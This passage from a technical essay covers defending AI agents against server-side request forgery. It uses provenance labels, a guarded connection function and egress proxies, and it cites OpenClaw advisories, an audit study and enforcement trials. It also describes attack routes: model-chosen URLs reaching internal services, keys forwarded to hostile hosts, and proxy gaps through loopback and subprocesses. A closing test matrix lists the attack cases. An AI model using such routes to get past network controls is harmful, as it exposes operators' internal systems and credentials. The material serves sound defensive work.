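The words "able to determine" matter when a program has kept no labels. The program must then include in P everyone who could have written any configuration layer, so it would have to refuse the operator's own search server whenever a stranger's project was open. If a label records that the address came from the operator's file, the program can leave the project's author out of P and allow this legitimate connection, while still using labels to block dangerous ones.

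A model doesn't count as determining the host if it only selects from a list of entries that the operator approved for that tool. OpenClaw's repaired gateway tool works this way.

### A connection function that requires a label

All of a program's tools should open connections through one function, which makes the decision immediately before connecting:

```
connect(tool, address, key):
    source = address.source
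    if source is missing or unknown: source = "untrusted"

    target = parse(address.url)              # http or https only
    ips = resolve(target.host)               # refuse if this fails
    refuse if any of ips is link-local or a metadata address

    exempt = (source is "operator"
              and target.origin is in approved_origins[tool])
    refuse if not exempt and any of ips is not public
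    refuse if there is a key and target.origin is not in key.origins

    response = send(ips[0], target, key)     # no second lookup
    if response is not a redirect: return response

    next = { url: response.location, source: "remote" }
    if next has the same origin as target: next.source = source
    else: key = none
    return connect(tool, next, key)          # at most 3 redirects
```

Here `approved_origins[tool]` contains the endpoints the operator configured for one tool, and `key.origins` contains the origins the operator supplied the key for. In a statically typed language, a programmer can make the label mandatory, so code that omits it won't compile. The second line of the function covers older code and add-ons that still omit the label.

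The function needs the label as well as the list of approved origins, because some tools handle both kinds of address. Suppose the search tool follows a citation that redirects to `http://localhost:8888`. That origin is on the search tool's list, so only the label `remote` shows that a stranger chose it. The list is enough for the page fetcher, which has no approved private origins, so the function would refuse its request for the same address without looking at a label. The program also needs labels when it builds the list, to keep a project's addresses off it.

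OpenClaw has a simpler version of this arrangement. In the fix for the lost DNS pin recorded in OSV, the programmer declares each piece of code trusted or untrusted instead of labelling each value. This stops working if someone reuses trusted code for a URL from the model.

### Labels and the language model

Ordinary code can keep a configured address labelled with its source from when it reads the file until it opens the connection. A language model can't, because it reads text from the user, a project and several web pages, then writes a new string with no record of which text it came from.

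*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with web browsers. A browser usually loads a script from an explicit URL, so it can apply rules based on the script's source, but the source of an instruction given to an agent is hard to assess. The source matters because agents are supposed to change their plans in response to what they read. The paper distinguishes a useful change of plan from a prompt injection by where the text came from and how much it changes the plan.

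A value labeled `model` is therefore trusted only as much as the least trusted party whose text the model may have read, so the agent refuses to open the office wiki even when the user pasted the link.

A program could recover some labels by storing the URLs in the user's messages and marking exact matches as `user`. But people also paste in emails and error reports that contain other people's links, so a match would show only that the URL appeared in the user's message, not that the user chose it.

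CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, have the agent first write a short program for the task, so that ordinary analysis can follow each value through it. A link could pass from a search step to a fetching step as a variable and keep its label, because the model wouldn't have to copy it out. The designs depend on tools with clearly defined operations and would be harder to apply to an agent that works by clicking on a screen.

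*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 papers with 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers studied trust and data labels, but none of the systems offered them. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries, and 15 asked for approval while running. Wang and colleagues think labels demand too much of users, who would have to consider where their data comes from in more detail than they are used to.

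That objection applies to labels that people assign by hand. In the design above, the program assigns them, and an operator would notice a label only when the program refused a connection. The survey counted features that users can see, so some products may already label values internally. Still, there is little field evidence of how often labels disrupt legitimate work.

### What an egress proxy adds

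An egress proxy is a server that handles all outgoing traffic and can refuse destinations. OpenClaw can send its web and WebSocket traffic through one, but the operator has to provide the proxy and write its rules. OpenClaw advises operators to have the proxy resolve each hostname itself and check the address just before connecting, so that the hostname's owner has little opportunity to change the address in between.

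The main benefit of a proxy is that one set of rules covers every tool, including any that a programmer forgot to protect. OpenClaw's image tool fetched addresses without calling the guard, but a proxy that refused private destinations would still have stopped it from reaching the office's cameras. OpenClaw also replaces the connection settings of common networking libraries so that they can't accidentally bypass the proxy.

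But the proxy has less information than the application. For an `https` request, it receives a hostname and port and opens a tunnel, and everything else is encrypted. It has no information about which tool made the request or who chose the address.

If the operator moves the search server to `http://10.0.0.5:8080`, the proxy has to allow that address or searches will fail. It will then also allow connections to that address from the page fetcher, the image tool and anything else in the program that uses the proxy.

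The operator can deal with this by keeping the application's own checks, as OpenClaw does for untrusted destinations even when a proxy is active. Alternatively, the operator can give tools separate network identities. For example, the search tool could run as a separate service with its own proxy account, and the proxy could allow 10.0.0.5 only for that account. This takes more work in OpenClaw, whose documentation describes a single proxy address for the whole process.

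#### Bypass lists and loopback

A bypass list such as `NO_PROXY` has the same limitation, because an entry for `localhost` applies to every tool. Earlier versions of OpenClaw therefore cleared the list while the proxy was active and allowed direct connections only to specific local services, such as the gateway at its exact host and port.

This strictness later caused failures. Version 2026.9.4 added a local relay that listens on a temporary port for requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenClaw could send traffic meant for the relay to the outside proxy, and users saw errors or broken connections.

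By default, OpenClaw currently sends all loopback traffic directly and replaces `NO_PROXY` with a list of loopback addresses. It still ignores any other exceptions that were in `NO_PROXY`. It clears `NO_PROXY` completely only in two stricter modes, `proxy` and `block`.

The search server, database and administration panel on the example host all use loopback addresses. In the default mode, connections to them do not pass through the proxy, so the application's check is the only network control that can stop a request to a model-chosen URL from reaching the database.

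An operator can choose the `proxy` mode and run the proxy on the same host, with a rule that allows port 8888 and blocks the database's port. A proxy on another machine wouldn't work, because `localhost` would then refer to that machine. OpenClaw warns that the `proxy` mode can break its own local connections.

#### Traffic outside the proxy

OpenClaw's proxy setting covers the common ways that JavaScript programs make web requests. It doesn't cover IRC connections, and other code that opens low-level connections may bypass it. A program that the model starts, such as `curl`, may also bypass it, because a separate program uses the proxy only if it reads and follows the proxy variables.

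A firewall can close most of these gaps by blocking every outgoing connection that doesn't come from the proxy. If the proxy's address were missing, the agent would then lose its connection instead of running unprotected. In OpenClaw, the address alone now activates the proxy, so deleting it turns the protection off. OpenClaw used to have a separate switch for the proxy and, according to its earlier documentation, refused to start if the switch was on but the address was missing.

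Claude Desktop also has uneven coverage. Anthropic notes that three parts of the product make network connections and don't all find the corporate proxy in the same way. The desktop app fetches pages in some kinds of session and the Claude Code engine fetches them in others, so an administrator who tests only one kind could miss a problem in another.

### An audit of OpenClaw's source code

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how well automated tools can find flaws in the code between a model and the machine it runs on. They tested only OpenClaw but expect their categories to fit similar agents.

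The study started with all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. It excluded those with no recoverable fix or no code its tools could scan, which left 446. The largest group, 77 advisories, concerned bypassed authorisation. Another 20 concerned SSRF, and 16 concerned incomplete lists of forbidden values.

Zhang and colleagues sorted flaws by the boundary at which the program should have checked something.

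| Boundary | What the check should establish |
|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt or memory | The text can safely appear among trusted instructions |
| A value entering a command or program loader | The value is safe to run or load |
| An action on a file or other resource | The action stays within its permitted limits |
| A request or log entry leaving the program | The address or message is safe to send |
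| A caller using a function | The caller has permission to use it |

SSRF belongs to the fourth boundary. But whether a request should be allowed depends on who supplied the address, so the check also needs the kind of information that the fifth boundary uses.

The researchers wrote new rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that search source code for risky patterns. They based the rules on 229 advisories from before 1 April and tested them on the 217 that came later. On the later advisories, the new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Across both groups, CodeQL found 2 of the 20 SSRF flaws with its standard rules and 16 with the new ones.

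These rates are somewhat generous because a flaw counted as found if a tool flagged anything in a file that the fix changed. The tools were much worse at finding incomplete lists. CodeQL found half of them at best, since code with a missing entry looks just like correct code.

False alarms were a bigger problem. On OpenClaw's code from 5 June, each tool produced more than 3,400 findings. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged only 3 of each 25 to be real matches for the pattern. One reason was that many rules relied on variable names to identify values an attacker could control, so they often flagged trusted values such as the operator's configuration.

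Without labels, a variable called `url` might contain the address of the operator's search server or a stranger's link, and neither a code scanner nor the program's connection function can easily distinguish the two. If connection functions accepted only addresses labelled with their source, a scanner could look for code that opens a connection from a plain string, which is much easier to recognise.

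### Testing enforcement outside the agent

Zhang and colleagues studied how to find missing checks. In trials published in August 2026, Millstone and colleagues examined how much difference the checks make when they run outside the model. The program that enforces the checks sits between the agent and a business system. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can tighten that limit for a particular agent but never loosen it. If the program can't identify the agent or load its policy, it refuses the call.

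As with the combining rule, adding a restriction here can never give an agent more access. But the program decides based on which agent is calling and what the call would do, and it doesn't track who supplied each value. The results therefore support making the decision in code, but they aren't evidence for or against provenance labels.

The researchers gave four models 71 tasks involving imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. The large drop in forbidden disclosures and actions reported earlier counts every trial equally. When the researchers weighted each group of related scenarios equally, the drop was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

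The trials also show why the timing of a check matters. Written rules in the prompt reduced the share of final answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The rules mostly kept the models from repeating data they had already received. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages had the same weakness, because it acted only after the tools had run. A reviewer that reads the agent's answer would likewise be too late to stop a network request from connecting.

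Enforcement was also effective against an attacker that adapted its messages to the agent's replies. Forbidden disclosures or actions occurred in 173 of 231 such trials with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with enforcement added.

The effect on ordinary work is harder to judge. The number of completed tasks fell partly by design, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was meant to deny or hold for approval. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to show how often enforcement would obstruct harmless requests. The share of trials in which the agent did useful work without breaking the policy rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, as scored by the main AI judge.

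Some information still leaked. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it filtered records by a hidden field and learned about the contents from the number of results. The imitation systems also mishandled some filtered queries, which affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding those trials changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

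### A test matrix

A developer can turn the published flaws into tests that run whenever the code changes. Each test needs a working server at the forbidden address, because otherwise a failed connection might only mean that nothing was listening. OpenClaw's command for testing a proxy starts a temporary local server and tries to reach it through the proxy. For other forbidden addresses that an operator lists, the command counts a connection error as a failed test, since the error could have a cause other than the proxy refusing the request.

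The tests also need cases that should succeed, or a program that refused every connection would pass. They should cover several kinds of private address, because the range check that OSV describes blocked some private ranges but missed others.

The rows below assume the default settings and the example host's search server. The expected results for the first two rows come from OpenClaw's rules for SearXNG.

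| Who supplied the value | Destination or value | Expected result | Flaw the test would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, for the search tool | `http://localhost:8888` | Allow | None, but it catches a check that blocks self-hosted search |
| Operator, for the search tool | A public `https` server that redirects to 10.0.0.5 | Refuse the redirect | Google's Toolbox followed such redirects (CVE-2026-14540) |
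| Operator, with an API key | A service that redirects to another public host | Follow without the key | OpenClaw forwarded keys in custom headers (CVE-2026-32913) |
| User, through a link opened in the browser tool | `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` | Refuse unless the operator has listed the host | The browser tool's permissive default |
| Project, before the user trusts the folder | A stranger's server as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | Send nothing | Claude Code sent the user's key (CVE-2026-21852) |
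| Project, in a `.env` file | A stranger's server as `MINIMAX_API_HOST` | Ignore the value | OpenClaw sent the operator's key (CVE-2026-44992) |
| Model, to the page fetcher | A newspaper's website | Allow after checks | None, but it catches a check that blocks ordinary pages |
| Model, to the page fetcher | 198.18.0.1 | Refuse | The incomplete range check fixed in version 2026.2.22 |
| Model, to the page fetcher with `HTTP_PROXY` set | A hostname that is public when checked and private for the proxy | Connect only to the checked address | The lost DNS pin (CVE-2026-22181) |
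| Model, to the image tool | A camera at 192.168.1.30 | Refuse | The image tool that never called the guard |
| Model, to the gateway tool | `ws://10.0.0.5:19001` | Refuse | The unrestricted `gatewayUrl` argument (CVE-2026-26322) |
| Model, as a configuration change | The private-network switch turned on | Refuse the change | The forbidden list that missed the SSRF policy |
| Model, through a configured page reader | `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` | The page reader refuses | JPMorgan's server fetched any URL it received |
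| Caller of a shared model server | A public address as `api_base` | Never attach the operator's key | LiteLLM sent its key to the caller's address (CVE-2024-6587) |
| Remote content, through a citation | A redirect to `http://localhost:8888` | Refuse | OpenClaw followed citations under the looser policy |
| No label | `http://localhost:8888` | Refuse | None yet, but it catches new code that omits the label |
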